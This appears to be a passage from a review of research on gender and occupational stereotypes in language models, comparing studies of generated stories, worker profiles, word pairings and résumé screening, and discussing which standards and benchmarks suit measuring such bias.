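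SFT could also increase the number of female characters indirectly. It teaches the model to write like a helpful assistant, and the base model may already have associated that kind of writing with female characters. If so, even tuning examples that mention no people could have this effect.

### Why the two base models differ

The older OLMo base model wrote about fewer women than US labour shares would predict in most occupations, whereas the OLMo 3 base model wrote about more women than predicted in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered before choosing their 15. An unusual choice of 15 occupations therefore can't be the only reason for the difference.

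The prompts are one possible reason. Thaler and colleagues gave the older model a few words to continue, such as "The engineer works". The prompt for OLMo 3 described a writing task in which the story was to fill in missing details, such as name, gender and ethnicity, and describe the person's background, aspirations and challenges. A model may default to "he" in an ordinary sentence but generate a female character when the prompt draws attention to gender. Text that resembles a writing exercise may also contain more female engineers than ordinary web pages do.

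The training is another possible explanation. Ettinger and colleagues included examples of instructions and step-by-step reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. The OLMo 3 "base" model had therefore already learned from some of the kinds of material that developers use to make an assistant. Post-training increased the number of women in the models' output in both studies, so earlier exposure to similar material could have had the same effect. The rest of the training text had also changed and may have contained more women.

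Differences in measurement probably matter less. Thaler and colleagues discarded texts that mentioned both men and women, while Gadhia and colleagues classified the main character and could also use names. This difference could change the percentages but is unlikely to reverse the direction for nearly every job.

Researchers could separate the first two explanations without training a new model, because the Allen Institute has published OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after midtraining. They could give both checkpoints the short sentence openings and the longer writing task. The female lean would probably come from the prompt if it appeared only with the writing task, and from the material added in midtraining if it appeared only after that stage.

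Explaining the effect of SFT would require a new experiment. Researchers could fine-tune the same base model twice, once on the original examples and once on a copy that reverses the genders of the workers in the answers. If those genders caused the shift toward women, the second model should write about more men. If both models wrote about more women, the cause would have to be something else in the tuning.

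## Model outputs beside surveys and labour statistics

Researchers can't retrain the models behind commercial chatbots on edited text, as they can with OLMo, so they give the finished model a task and compare its output with human data or with its output for the other sex. The results depend heavily on the task. Models tend to answer that most engineers are men when asked who usually does the job, but 78% of the fictional engineers generated by Google's Gemini 2.5 were women.

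### Direct questions and scripts

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, asked people and models the same question. They recruited 695 adults through Facebook advertisements: 260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States. Participants rated who most often did each of 22 roles in their country, on a five-point scale from almost always men (−2) to almost always women (2). Twelve roles were occupations, including engineer, doctor and legislator but no legal job, and ten were domestic activities, such as grocery shopping.

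The American answers followed employment statistics closely, with a correlation of 0.95 across the 12 occupations. But with only 30 respondents, if the answers about a job had a standard deviation of 1, the average for that job would have a margin of error of about ±0.36. The survey can therefore be used to rank American jobs, but not to measure precisely how male each job seems to people. In India, the correlation was 0.42 overall and 0.89 for five formal jobs, including engineer and doctor. The researchers attribute the lower figure to official statistics that miss much of women's informal work.

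They tested eight models. Five were general-purpose: GPT-5.1, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small. Developers had adapted the other three to local languages: Sarvam-M for India, UlizaLlama3 for Kenya and N-ATLaS for Nigeria.

In the direct test, the researchers asked each model who typically did a job in a given country and told it not to refuse. They used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to convert the replies to the survey's scale. For the five general-purpose models, the average correlation with the survey was 0.81. The question concerns descriptive beliefs, so the answer that engineering is mostly men's work isn't biased by this standard, because the people surveyed gave the same answer.

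The researchers then asked for scripts and other media about people such as "an American person working as a medical doctor", without mentioning gender. They scored a male main character as −2, a female one as 2 and anything else as 0. Compared with the direct answers, the scores moved 0.72 towards men (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.10). The scale spans four points, so this shift equals about 18 percentage points more men if "most often men" means 75% men, as the researchers assume. Three other ways of scoring the direct answers gave smaller shifts, from 0.42 to 0.58, so the direction of the shift is more certain than its size.

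The shift did not occur in the jobs closest to STEM and law. The table shows the average scores for six occupations across all models and languages, converted into the share of men.

| Occupation | Men, direct answers | Men, scripts and other media |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator | 86% | 67% |
| Engineer | 82% | 76% |
| Doctor | 70% | 58% |
| University teacher | 54% | 61% |
| Secretary | 27% | 37% |
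| Primary teacher | 7% | 38% |

Legislators, engineers and doctors were less often men in the scripts than in the direct answers, although the overall shift was toward men. Most of that shift came from domestic activities and from jobs that people associate with women. Kazemi and colleagues argue that the exceptions arose because the direct answers for these jobs already included so many men that the scripts could hardly include more. That could explain why the share of men didn't rise, but not why it fell by 19 points for legislators. Post-training may have contributed to the fall, since it added more women to OLMo's stories about scientists and lawyers than to those about builders.

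The language of the request made a large difference. In Hindi, the share of men rose from 51% in the direct answers to 84% in the scripts, and in Yoruba from 39% to 72%. In English, with American characters, it rose only from 41% to 51%. A developer who tested these models only in English would miss most of the problem in India. The published share of men in English scripts is 51.3% for American, Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian characters alike. Four identical results are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the researchers probably pooled the English scripts. If they did, the comparison isolates the effect of language but not of nationality.

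Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the gender imbalance in film and television, where men outnumber women by about three to one. On average, 66% of the characters in the general-purpose models' scripts were men. But two similar averages are weak evidence of a common cause, and the ratio in the English scripts was far from three to one.

UlizaLlama3 provides a better clue that training data matter. Its developers tuned it on conversations dominated by pregnant women and new mothers, and it was the only model whose scripts shifted towards women (by 0.26). N-ATLaS, which is also built on Llama 3, shifted towards men by 0.75. But UlizaLlama3 wrote in Swahili and N-ATLaS in Hausa and Yoruba, so the difference in language could explain some of the gap.

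The researchers also tried to correct the shift with instructions. When they asked for balanced representation, or told the models not to default to a male protagonist, nearly all the models overshot towards women. For GPT-5.1, the correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the first instruction and to −0.09 with the second. The negative values mean that GPT-5.1 now cast women slightly more often in the roles people associate with men, rather than adding women equally to every role. Asking for the actual demographics of each job avoided the overshoot but didn't reliably bring the scripts closer to the survey.

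### Profiles of invented workers

A model's characters can be compared with the survey or with labour statistics. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the share of women in the US workforce as their standard. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of workers in 41 occupations. Each profile had to include the person's name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and a short biography. For each occupation, they collected 1,000 profiles from DeepSeek and 10,000 from each of the other models, and compared them with employment figures for 2023.

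The models rarely mixed men and women within a job. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, GPT-4 gave 99% the same gender, and Gemini 89%. As with children's drawings of scientists, always choosing the more likely sex turns a modest imbalance into a complete one.

As a result, a small change in the model could switch a whole occupation from men to women. In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, the profiles and the workforce had opposite gender majorities. In 20 of these, the workforce was mostly male but the profiles were mostly female. Three of the four models made most chemists women, although women are 36% of US chemists. Gemini overrepresented women the most. Women made up 85% of its software developers, compared with 20% in the workforce, and 78% of its engineers, compared with 15%.

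Women were also over-represented among biologists, while men were most over-represented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. The published text gives no percentage of women for lawyers, so the audit provides much more evidence about STEM than about law.

Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that models exaggerate the gender differences between jobs and also over-represent women on average. Both can be true at once. Suppose women hold 5%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the posts in four jobs, but make up 0%, 60%, 100% and 100% of a model's profiles for those jobs. The model exaggerates at both ends, making the most male job entirely male and the two mostly female jobs entirely female. The average share of women still rises from 46% to 65%, mainly because the second job goes from 30% to 60% women and the third from 60% to 100%.

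In the real data, engineers and software developers resemble the second job. People will find exaggerated stereotypes if they look only at electricians and nurses, and the reverse if they look only at engineers. Kazemi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Chen and others, *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, whose title describes the combination well.

Even the claim about the average depends on the method. The researchers fitted a curve relating the profiles to the workforce and used it to estimate the share of women in the profiles for a job with 36% women in the workforce, the median in their data. The estimate was 7 to 11 percentage points above the workforce share for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, but 8 points below it for Gemini. The Gemini result is odd because Gemini switched more male-dominated jobs to women than any other model did.

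The likely reason is that the researchers used a regression that gives less weight to jobs far from the curve, and Gemini's results for engineers and software developers are very far from it. The coefficients from their ordinary regression put Gemini about one point above the workforce instead. Pooling all four models with the first regression gives a figure 6 points below the workforce, although three of the four models were above it. The results for individual jobs are easier to trust than these averages.

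Van der Linden and colleagues count any systematic departure from the workforce as a distortion, but don't assume that every distortion is harmful. They note that overrepresenting women in high-status jobs could look aspirational, and that employment figures reflect past inequities. A model that matched the workforce perfectly would show no distortion by this measure, but would portray 85% of engineers as men.

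We can't say exactly why Gemini's engineers were mostly women while those in Kazemi and colleagues' scripts were about three-quarters men. The two studies had no models in common. Their tasks also differed, because a profile with a gender field requires an explicit choice, whereas gender can come up in passing in a script. Many of the scripts were also in languages in which the models produced more men. Van der Linden and colleagues used the same wording for every request, and providers have since retired some of the versions they tested, so nobody can try new wordings on the same full set of models.

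### Word-pairing tests

Developers train chatbots not to endorse stereotypes, so asking one whether men are better at science usually produces a denial. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues tested eight models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 2, for associations that remain after this training. Kazemi and colleagues cite the paper to support their own results.

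Their main test borrows the pairings of the IAT but not its timing. The researchers give a model two names, such as "Ben" and "Julia", and a list of words, and ask it to write one of the names beside each word. The score is:

score = share of Ben's words that are stereotypically male + share of Julia's words that are stereotypically female − 1

Suppose the list has eight science words and eight arts words. If the model gives Ben seven science words and one arts word, and gives Julia the rest, the score is 7/8 + 7/8 − 1, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the model sorted every word by the stereotype, 0 means the names made no difference, and −1 means the model reversed the stereotype completely. Bai and colleagues found stereotypical associations across many topics, including one between men and science, in models that had passed explicit tests.

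A model can generate a denial that women are worse at science and still pair "Ben" with "physics" without contradiction, just as a person can reject a stereotype and know what it is. The task also doesn't allow the answer "neither". If the model slightly favours Ben for each science word, it may still assign all of them to Ben, so a high score doesn't have to mean a strong association. The result is relative, like an IAT score.

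This test is stricter than a comparison with the survey or the workforce, because any association counts as bias, even an accurate one. A model that put "Ben" beside "engineer" and "Julia" beside "paralegal" would get the maximum bias score, even though those pairings match the US workforce.

Bai and colleagues also had models choose between two people, because a comparison can reveal a preference that separate ratings hide. This task is closer to a real decision but still artificial. Kazemi and colleagues cite research by Lum and others that found no correlation between bias on short, artificial tests and bias in more realistic tasks. We therefore can't use a word-pairing score to predict whether a model will write about women engineers or treat their job applications fairly.

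In a 2026 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Lee and Lai used a measure similar to the IAT's response times to study reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They counted the tokens a model used while working out its answer. Models such as OpenAI's o3-mini used more tokens when the instructions paired groups and attributes against the stereotype than when the pairing matched it.

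Here, bias means using more tokens for the unusual pairing, so a model can show bias even if it sorts every word correctly. But the reason for the extra tokens is unclear. The pairing may be harder for the model because it occurs less often in the training text, or the model may use the tokens to consider whether the instructions are offensive. Human response times are similarly ambiguous, but researchers can at least read a model's written reasoning.

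### Writing and screening résumés

Employers and job seekers already use language models, which makes résumés a more practical test. *Automating inequality?*, published in November 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), examined gender bias in both writing and judging résumés. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, and the researchers randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the request. Under their registered plan, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, the request would indicate that the job seeker was a woman, indicate that the job seeker was a man, or give no information about gender.

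*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, lists the six models as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The models described women more often than men as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. People ascribe much the same communal traits to women in opinion polls. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, a program could still tell whether the models had written a résumé for a woman or a man 81% of the time. Guessing between two equally common groups would be right 50% of the time.

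The models then scored the applicants, and women and men scored almost the same on average across all 98 occupations. But in occupations where women hold no more than 10% of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. Where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, they scored higher by about the same amount.

If the pattern holds for individual jobs, a woman applying to be a computer network architect would lose points, since women hold 8% of those jobs in the United States. A man applying to be a paralegal would also be at a disadvantage. Lawyers and judges are near the middle, so we would expect little difference.

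This result may explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies. In *Auditing large language models*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues changed applications to imply that candidates belonged to different groups and found that models slightly favoured women. They suspected that post-training was responsible. An audit can also get that result by choosing jobs where most workers are women, or the opposite result by choosing male-dominated ones. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School argues that auditors should test each occupation separately, because a model can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation.

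The study uses an equal-treatment standard, under which a model is biased if it judges a woman differently from a comparable man. Applying this standard requires neither a survey nor employment statistics. A model could match the US workforce by making 43% of its invented lawyers women and still be biased if it gave women's résumés lower scores than comparable men's.

According to Antipov, the gap had two sources. Models scored the same résumé differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender, and the scores also varied with the different wording the models had used in men's and women's résumés. A woman could therefore receive a lower score even if the employer never learned her gender, because the model that wrote her résumé had been given that information.

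A difference of 2.7% can affect who gets an interview, because employers often interview only applicants above some cut-off. For example, if applicants' scores were spread evenly between 75 and 85 and the cut-off was 80, taking two points off every woman's score would reduce the share of women who pass from 50% to 30%. The effect was smaller in the researchers' simulated hiring, where women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first stage.

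The models also suggested lower pay for women when the researchers stated the applicant's gender. The difference averaged 1.6%, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000, and reached about $186 in occupations with especially large pay gaps. A woman who asked a model what salary to request might follow its advice without knowing that it would have suggested more to a man.

This contrasts with the invented workers in van der Linden and colleagues' audit. The median gap between the salaries that GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral gave men and women in the same occupation was zero, compared with $7,592 a year in the employment data. Describing an imaginary worker and advising a real applicant are different tasks, and the two studies used different models, so equal salaries in the audit do not guarantee equal advice in the other study.

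When the researchers used names instead of stating the gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, while GPT 5.4 tended to do the opposite. An employer therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to another, or even to the same model when it has to infer gender from a name.

The experiments were in English, concerned the American labour market, and affected no real person's job or salary. They can't show how many women automated screening has rejected, because that also depends on how employers use the scores. But the random assignment is a strong reason to believe that the stated gender caused the differences within the experiments.

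Instructions worked no better here than they had for the scripts. Asking for gender neutrality changed very little. Carrasco Farré reports that asking models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, many times the gap it was meant to correct. Detailed information about education and experience made the men's and women's résumés more alike, but the models still scored them differently.

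## Human stereotype data as a benchmark for machines

Suppose a language model writes 10,000 short stories about American lawyers and makes 65% of the lawyers women. Whether that is biased, and by how much, depends on what we compare it with. We could use the actual share of women among US lawyers (42.9%), parity (50%) or people's estimates of the share. Students in Misersky and colleagues' study estimated 41%, but that figure is only an illustration here because they were in Britain and answered more than ten years ago.

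| Standard | Women expected | Model's difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 41% | +24 points |
| Labour share | 42.9% | +22.1 points |
| Parity | 50% | +15 points |

With 10,000 stories, chance could account for a difference of only about one percentage point, so the model wrote about too many women by all three standards. If only 46% of the lawyers had been women, there would have been too many by the human and labour standards but too few by parity. A developer who then added women would have reduced the bias by the parity standard but increased it by the other two.

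Bas (2024), in *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs*, compared five OpenAI models with all three standards. The measure was Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If p is the model's share of women and q is the share under the standard, it is:

divergence = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

For the invented lawyers, the divergence is 0.117 from the human rating, 0.099 from the labour share and 0.046 from parity. These values don't show the direction of the bias. A model that made 35% of its lawyers women would also have a divergence of 0.046 from parity, although its bias would be towards men.

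Bas found that every model was closer to US labour shares than to human ratings, and that all were far from parity. Even GPT-4o, the model closest to parity, diverged 90% more from an even split than from the labour shares. The method alone could make the models look closer to the labour shares than to the ratings, so this result doesn't establish that they had learned facts about the workforce rather than stereotypes. The models read sentences such as "Accountant maintains financial records and prepares budgets" and had to answer "male" or "female", which encourages extreme probabilities. People's ratings are more moderate than the labour shares, so an extreme answer will usually be further from the ratings than from the shares.

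For example, if women hold 10% of the posts in an occupation but people estimate 29%, a model that gives "female" a probability of 1% has a divergence of 0.07 from the workforce and 0.30 from the ratings. The model seems about four times closer to the workforce only because its probability is more extreme than either figure. Bas also used different lists for the two comparisons, with 404 entries for the ratings and 316 for the labour shares, so some of the difference could come from the choice of jobs.

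### Ranking jobs correctly while exaggerating the differences

Many studies report the correlation between a model's output and human ratings. In this invented example, both models have a correlation of 1 with the ratings. The numbers are percentages of women.

| Occupation | Human rating | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Judge | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Lawyer | 45% | 40% | 65% |
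| Medical scientist | 55% | 60% | 75% |
| Paralegal | 70% | 90% | 90% |

Model A doubles each job's distance from 50%, so it exaggerates every skew. People's estimates of the share of women differ by 40 points between engineers and paralegals, but Model A's differ by 80. Its average share of women is 46%, close to the human average of 48%, so a researcher who checked only the correlation and the average would miss this exaggeration. Model B adds 20 points to every job, which makes its shares of women too high by the human standard but keeps the differences between jobs the same.

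The two models differ in the slope of the line relating output to ratings, which is 2 for Model A and 1 for Model B. Researchers therefore need to report the slope and the average difference as well as the correlation.

Van der Linden and colleagues do this with labour shares instead of ratings. Building on Kay and colleagues' study of Google Image Search, they separate an overall surplus or shortage of women from an exaggeration of the differences between jobs. They fit an S-shaped curve, which flattens near 0% and 100%, because a straight line gives impossible values when exaggeration is strong. For example, doubling the distance from 50% would take a job with 20% women to −10%.

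The ranking and the level can also change independently. When Kazemi and colleagues moved from direct questions to scripts, the models' correlation with the survey fell by about 0.23 on average, and the share of men rose. By contrast, Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training OLMo 3 greatly raised the share of women while the stereotypical differences between jobs persisted. A developer who measured only the ranking would have seen little change.

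### Which standard suits which task

An occupational stereotype is a shared belief, so testing whether a model has learned one requires data on what people believe. Ratings are most informative for jobs where people's beliefs differ from the actual workforce. Judging may be such a job, because the British students estimated that 34% of judges were women, and women now hold about half of US judicial jobs. A model that made 34% of its American judges women would match the students' estimate better than the workforce. But it might have learned this from text about earlier decades, when fewer judges were women, so a good test would also need employment figures from those decades.

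Human ratings also suit tasks in which a model is supposed to respond as people do, such as predicting which sentences will surprise readers in a psychology study. They are a poor target for models used for ordinary writing, because a model that matched them perfectly would repeat people's mistakes. Kazemi and colleagues point out that a model tuned to a local survey would reproduce patterns that the people surveyed may be trying to change.

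Labour shares are the right standard for factual questions, such as how many American engineers are women. They are also the right standard for invented workers meant to represent real ones. If a company uses a model to invent 1,000 software developers for product research and 85% of them are women, the company will get a false picture of its customers.

It makes less sense to call a single fictional woman engineer inaccurate, since some engineers are women. Novelists also have no duty to copy labour shares, which reflect past barriers to women. Gadhia and colleagues say they use US employment data as a reference point that models don't have to match. These data have no category for non-binary workers.

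The case for parity is strongest when a request leaves the person's gender open, as when a user asks for an exam question about a lawyer and a client. The exam isn't meant to teach students who practises law. In an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, gendered pictures changed how people rated occupations, which is another reason not to repeat the workforce's gender imbalance when a task doesn't require it. Parity is also easy to apply because it needs no survey and never goes out of date.

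However, parity can make an answer false. A realistic story about an American law firm in 1890 would not make half the lawyers women. Van der Linden and colleagues mention a similar problem with race, in which Google's image generator produced implausible pictures of people of colour as Nazi soldiers. Parity also has to apply to each job separately, because a model that made every engineer a man and every paralegal a woman would still produce equal numbers of men and women overall if it wrote about both jobs equally often.

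Some tasks don't require a model to assign a gender. If a user writes "My lawyer hasn't called me back", a model can answer without guessing whether the lawyer is a man or a woman. Any "he" or "she" in the answer is an unsupported assumption, so researchers should count how often the model makes one rather than check whether it uses the two pronouns equally. Bas's test could not measure this because it allowed only "male" or "female" as answers.

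Neutral wording is harder in languages such as Italian and German, where many job titles show gender, and it would make some stories sound unnatural. It also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In the PNAS study of résumés, a program could usually identify the ones the models had written for women, even after the researchers removed names and pronouns. Equal treatment is a better standard than neutral wording when a model scores applicants.

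These arguments narrow the choice for a given task but don't always settle it. A children's story about engineers could reasonably show equal numbers of women and men to encourage girls, or match the workforce to show the job as it is. Kazemi and colleagues call this a value judgment for policymakers, affected communities and those who deploy models. Developers can't avoid the choice by doing nothing, because the model will then use whatever default it learned in training.

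### How people's answers differ from a model's

The students' 41% is the average of 136 people's differing estimates. Asking a model the same question 136 times doesn't produce a sample of 136 people. The model's answers vary because it picks words partly at random, and at a low temperature they may hardly vary at all.

Van der Linden and colleagues measured this variation with entropy, which is 1 when an occupation has equal numbers of men and women and 0 when everyone in it has the same gender. The average was 0.66 for the US workforce, 0.45 for Gemini and between 0.15 and 0.30 for the other three models. A model can therefore match people's beliefs about which sex is more common in a job and still leave out almost everyone of the other sex who does it. An average rating also can't show that a single story is biased, because each story has to give its lawyer a gender.

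The date of the ratings also matters. Bas compared recent models with ratings that Kennison and Trofe published in 2003, and acknowledges that newer ratings might give different results. If stereotypes have changed since 2003, a model that reflects current beliefs would seem biased because the ratings are out of date.

Ratings from one country also aren't always a valid benchmark for another. The Americans in Kazemi and colleagues' survey saw secretaries as mostly women, while the Indians saw them as mostly men. A model that portrayed Indian secretaries as women would match American beliefs and contradict Indian ones. The respondents were also younger, more urban and more educated than their countries' populations, because the researchers recruited them through Facebook. The researchers argue that such people are the most likely to use language models. That is a good reason to use their answers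 to judge what users will see, but not to treat those answers as the beliefs of a whole country.

Small differences in the question can greatly change the answers. The students estimated the percentage of women in each job, but Bas asked the models for the gender of one person. Someone who knew that 57% of lawyers are men could still answer "male" every time. To compare a model with people fairly, researchers should ask both the same question, as Kazemi and colleagues did in their direct test.

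Stories are harder to put on the same scale as ratings. In Kazemi and colleagues' survey, the answer "most often done by men" scored −1, while a male main character scored −2 and a female one scored 2. The average story score would also be −1 if three-quarters of the main characters were men (0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 2). But a model that always chose the more likely sex would score −2, even if it had the same information as the people who answered −1.

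The researchers checked whether this difference in scales had produced their main result. When they reduced the direct answers to the same three values as the scripts, about 75% of the shift towards men remained, although the remaining shift was only marginally significant in their strictest test. The difference in scales therefore probably explains some of the shift but not most of it.

The answers may also have been in the models' training data. Misersky and colleagues published their ratings, and the US employment figures are online, so a model could match either by recalling a table from that data. Bas wrote new sentences to avoid a related problem, test set contamination, in which the test itself is in the training data. New sentences prevent a model from recalling the questions, but not from recalling the ratings and employment figures that served as the answers.

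Models are less likely to have memorized the answers to Kazemi and colleagues' survey, because the researchers collected new answers and planned to release them only on publication. Memorization is also less of a concern when a model writes stories, because a model that can reproduce the percentage of women lawyers doesn't necessarily use that figure when choosing a fictional lawyer's gender.

### Whether the scores measure the same thing

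A model's word probabilities can resemble human ratings without measuring the same thing. Suppose that after "The lawyer said that", a model gives "he" a probability of 12% and "she" 8%, with the other 80% going to words such as "the". "She" then has 8 ÷ 20, or 40%, of the probability given to the two pronouns, almost the same as the students' 41%. The students were estimating how many lawyers are women, while the model was predicting the next word. Its probabilities also depend on how often people write about women lawyers and whom they quote. The two numbers could agree by chance and differ if the sentence began differently.

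Cosines in word embeddings have no natural unit, so if "lawyer" is 0.03 closer to "he" than to "she", we can't convert that difference directly into a percentage of lawyers or milliseconds on an IAT. We can check whether the same jobs score as more male on each measure, but not whether the machine's bias is larger than the human one.

Using the words "implicit" and "explicit" for both people and language models can suggest more similarity than there is. Psychologists infer people's associations partly because people may be unwilling or unable to report them. Kazemi and colleagues use both words for their two tasks but say they aren't claiming that models have a similar mental mechanism. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) proposes a framework, EcoLevels, to help researchers choose a bias test, reconcile conflicting results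 and predict whether a result will hold in real use.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework for measurement from political science. Researchers turn a broad idea, such as gender stereotyping, into an exact definition, design a way to measure what they have defined, and then collect the numbers. For lawyers, stereotyping might be defined as a difference between women's share of the lawyers in stories generated from prompts that don't specify gender and their share of working lawyers. The measuring tools would be the prompts and the program that classifies each character.

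Wallach and colleagues think that AI researchers often go straight from a broad idea to the tools for measuring it, without writing down a definition. As a result, two teams may argue about prompts when they disagree about what a stereotype is. A written definition also lets people who know the subject but not the software, such as women lawyers, join the argument.

They also list several ways to check whether a measure works. It should agree with other measures of the same thing, differ from measures of unrelated things, and predict outcomes that ought to follow from what it measures. Models' scores on mathematics tests, for instance, depend partly on how often particular numbers appear in the training data, which has little to do with reasoning. WEAT has a similar weakness, since its scores can depend on how common a word is.

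Wallach and colleagues argue that current tests are no longer sufficient now that people use these systems in so many real situations, despite the objection that the tests work well enough and that their universal use makes results easy to compare. They also warn against giving models human tests unchanged. Their approach requires researchers to state whether they chose parity or labour share as the standard for lawyers, but it can't determine which is right.

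### Standards built into benchmark datasets

A benchmark dataset is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them, so the people who build it choose a standard for everyone who uses it. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four well-known benchmarks: WinoBias, Winogender, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

WinoBias and Winogender test whether a program can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Both use labour statistics to decide which jobs count as men's or women's. A program does well on WinoBias if it is equally accurate whether or not the pronoun fits the stereotype, rather than if it matches the workforce. If it is right 90% of the time when "he" refers to the engineer and "she" to the secretary, but only 70% when the pronouns are swapped, its bias is 20 points. Winogender also checks whether the errors follow US employment figures.

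StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs rely on crowdworkers' judgments. For StereoSet, crowdworkers supplied stereotypical and anti-stereotypical associations with a group. For CrowS-Pairs, they wrote sentences about a disadvantaged group and matched each with a nearly identical sentence about an advantaged one. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, and the ideal score is 50%.

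The ideal score of 50% only requires a model to favor the stereotype in half of the sentence pairs, so it can hide large biases. A model that favored the stereotype in every pair about engineers and the opposite in every pair about lawyers would score 50% if there were equal numbers of each. The score also ignores how strongly a model favors one sentence. A pair counts the same whether the model gives one sentence a slightly higher probability than the other or a probability a thousand times higher.

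According to Wallach and colleagues, the definitions behind StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs were so broad that crowdworkers had to decide for themselves what a stereotype was. They may have disagreed about whether a true generalization counts. One worker could have treated "Engineers are usually men" as a stereotype and another as a fact, so a model could lose points for accuracy on some items but not others in the same benchmark.

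### Faults in the test items

Four members of Blodgett's team checked random samples of 100 pairs from the larger sets, and all 120 pairs in Winogender, for problems such as unclear stereotypes, mismatched groups and grammatical errors. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs with no faults other than basic ones, such as typos and inconsistent wording.

| Test | Pairs in the set | No faults | No faults or only basic ones |
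|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, choosing a word | 2,106 | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 2,123 | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, requiring world knowledge | 792 | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, solvable from syntax | 792 | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | 120 | 58% | 59% |

Proofreading would therefore not fix most of the pairs. In one StereoSet item about occupations, a model has to choose whether a civil servant was "a bureaucrat" or "a bee keeper" at heart, and neither choice is a harmful stereotype. Another item compares a caring mother with a mean one, so it can't test the more important stereotype that mothers are more caring than fathers. The paper's title refers to a StereoSet item on race that begins with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon.

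The pronoun tests have fewer faults, but some of these faults directly affect how the tests measure occupational stereotypes. In one WinoBias item, a laborer persuades a clerk to give up because "he" or "she" was stronger. If a program links "he" to the laborer, we can't tell whether it associates men with laboring or with strength. Other items have the wrong answer marked as correct, or have more than one possible answer.

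These percentages may make the benchmarks look worse than they are in practice, since a single fault of any kind was enough to count against a pair. Even a typo counted, though it probably has little effect on an average score. Defenders can also argue that random mistakes in hundreds of items partly cancel out, so a model with a strong bias should still score worse than one without it.

But some of the faults are systematic, so adding more items of the same kind would not remove the error. CrowS-Pairs writers often replaced the disadvantaged group in a sentence with white people, even when the original had nothing to do with race. A search found 18 sentences in which "poor" had become "white". StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores are therefore weak evidence about gender and jobs, while WinoBias and Winogender are more useful if researchers remove the faulty items.

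Blodgett and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should give up on crowdworkers. They think crowdworkers may produce a wider range of natural text than researchers would, and include stereotypes that matter to ordinary people. They suggest bringing in experts and people who have experienced harmful language, though this would be slower. They also worry that their criticism could discourage others from building benchmarks or testing models.

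### Whether short tests predict real use

Even a test without faults may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* found this problem with word embeddings, and Lum and colleagues later found it with language models in *Bias in Language Models* (2025). They took three standard measures based on predicting the next word (neutrality, skew and stereotype) and designed matching measures for longer texts. The models wrote children's bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English.

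Scores on the short tests did not correlate significantly with the results for longer texts. The comparison covered a limited number of models, so it could have missed a weak relationship. But a developer who used a short test to choose the least biased model for longer writing would have done no better than by guessing.

Short tests are still useful even if they don't predict the stories a model writes, because they are quick to run and researchers can repeat them exactly. Biderman and colleagues changed the pronouns in a model's training text and compared versions of the model on the same WinoBias items. Bias fell, which is good evidence that the pronouns had an effect, whether or not the model's stories changed too.

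WinoBias also tests a skill people need from models, which is working out whom a pronoun refers to. If a model summarizes a meeting between a lawyer and a paralegal and attributes the lawyer's advice to the paralegal because the notes say "she", the summary is wrong, regardless of the percentage of women in either job. A pronoun test is close to the real task for that use. The developer of a bedtime-story app would learn more from having the model write a few thousand stories and counting the men and women among the engineers and judges than from WinoBias.
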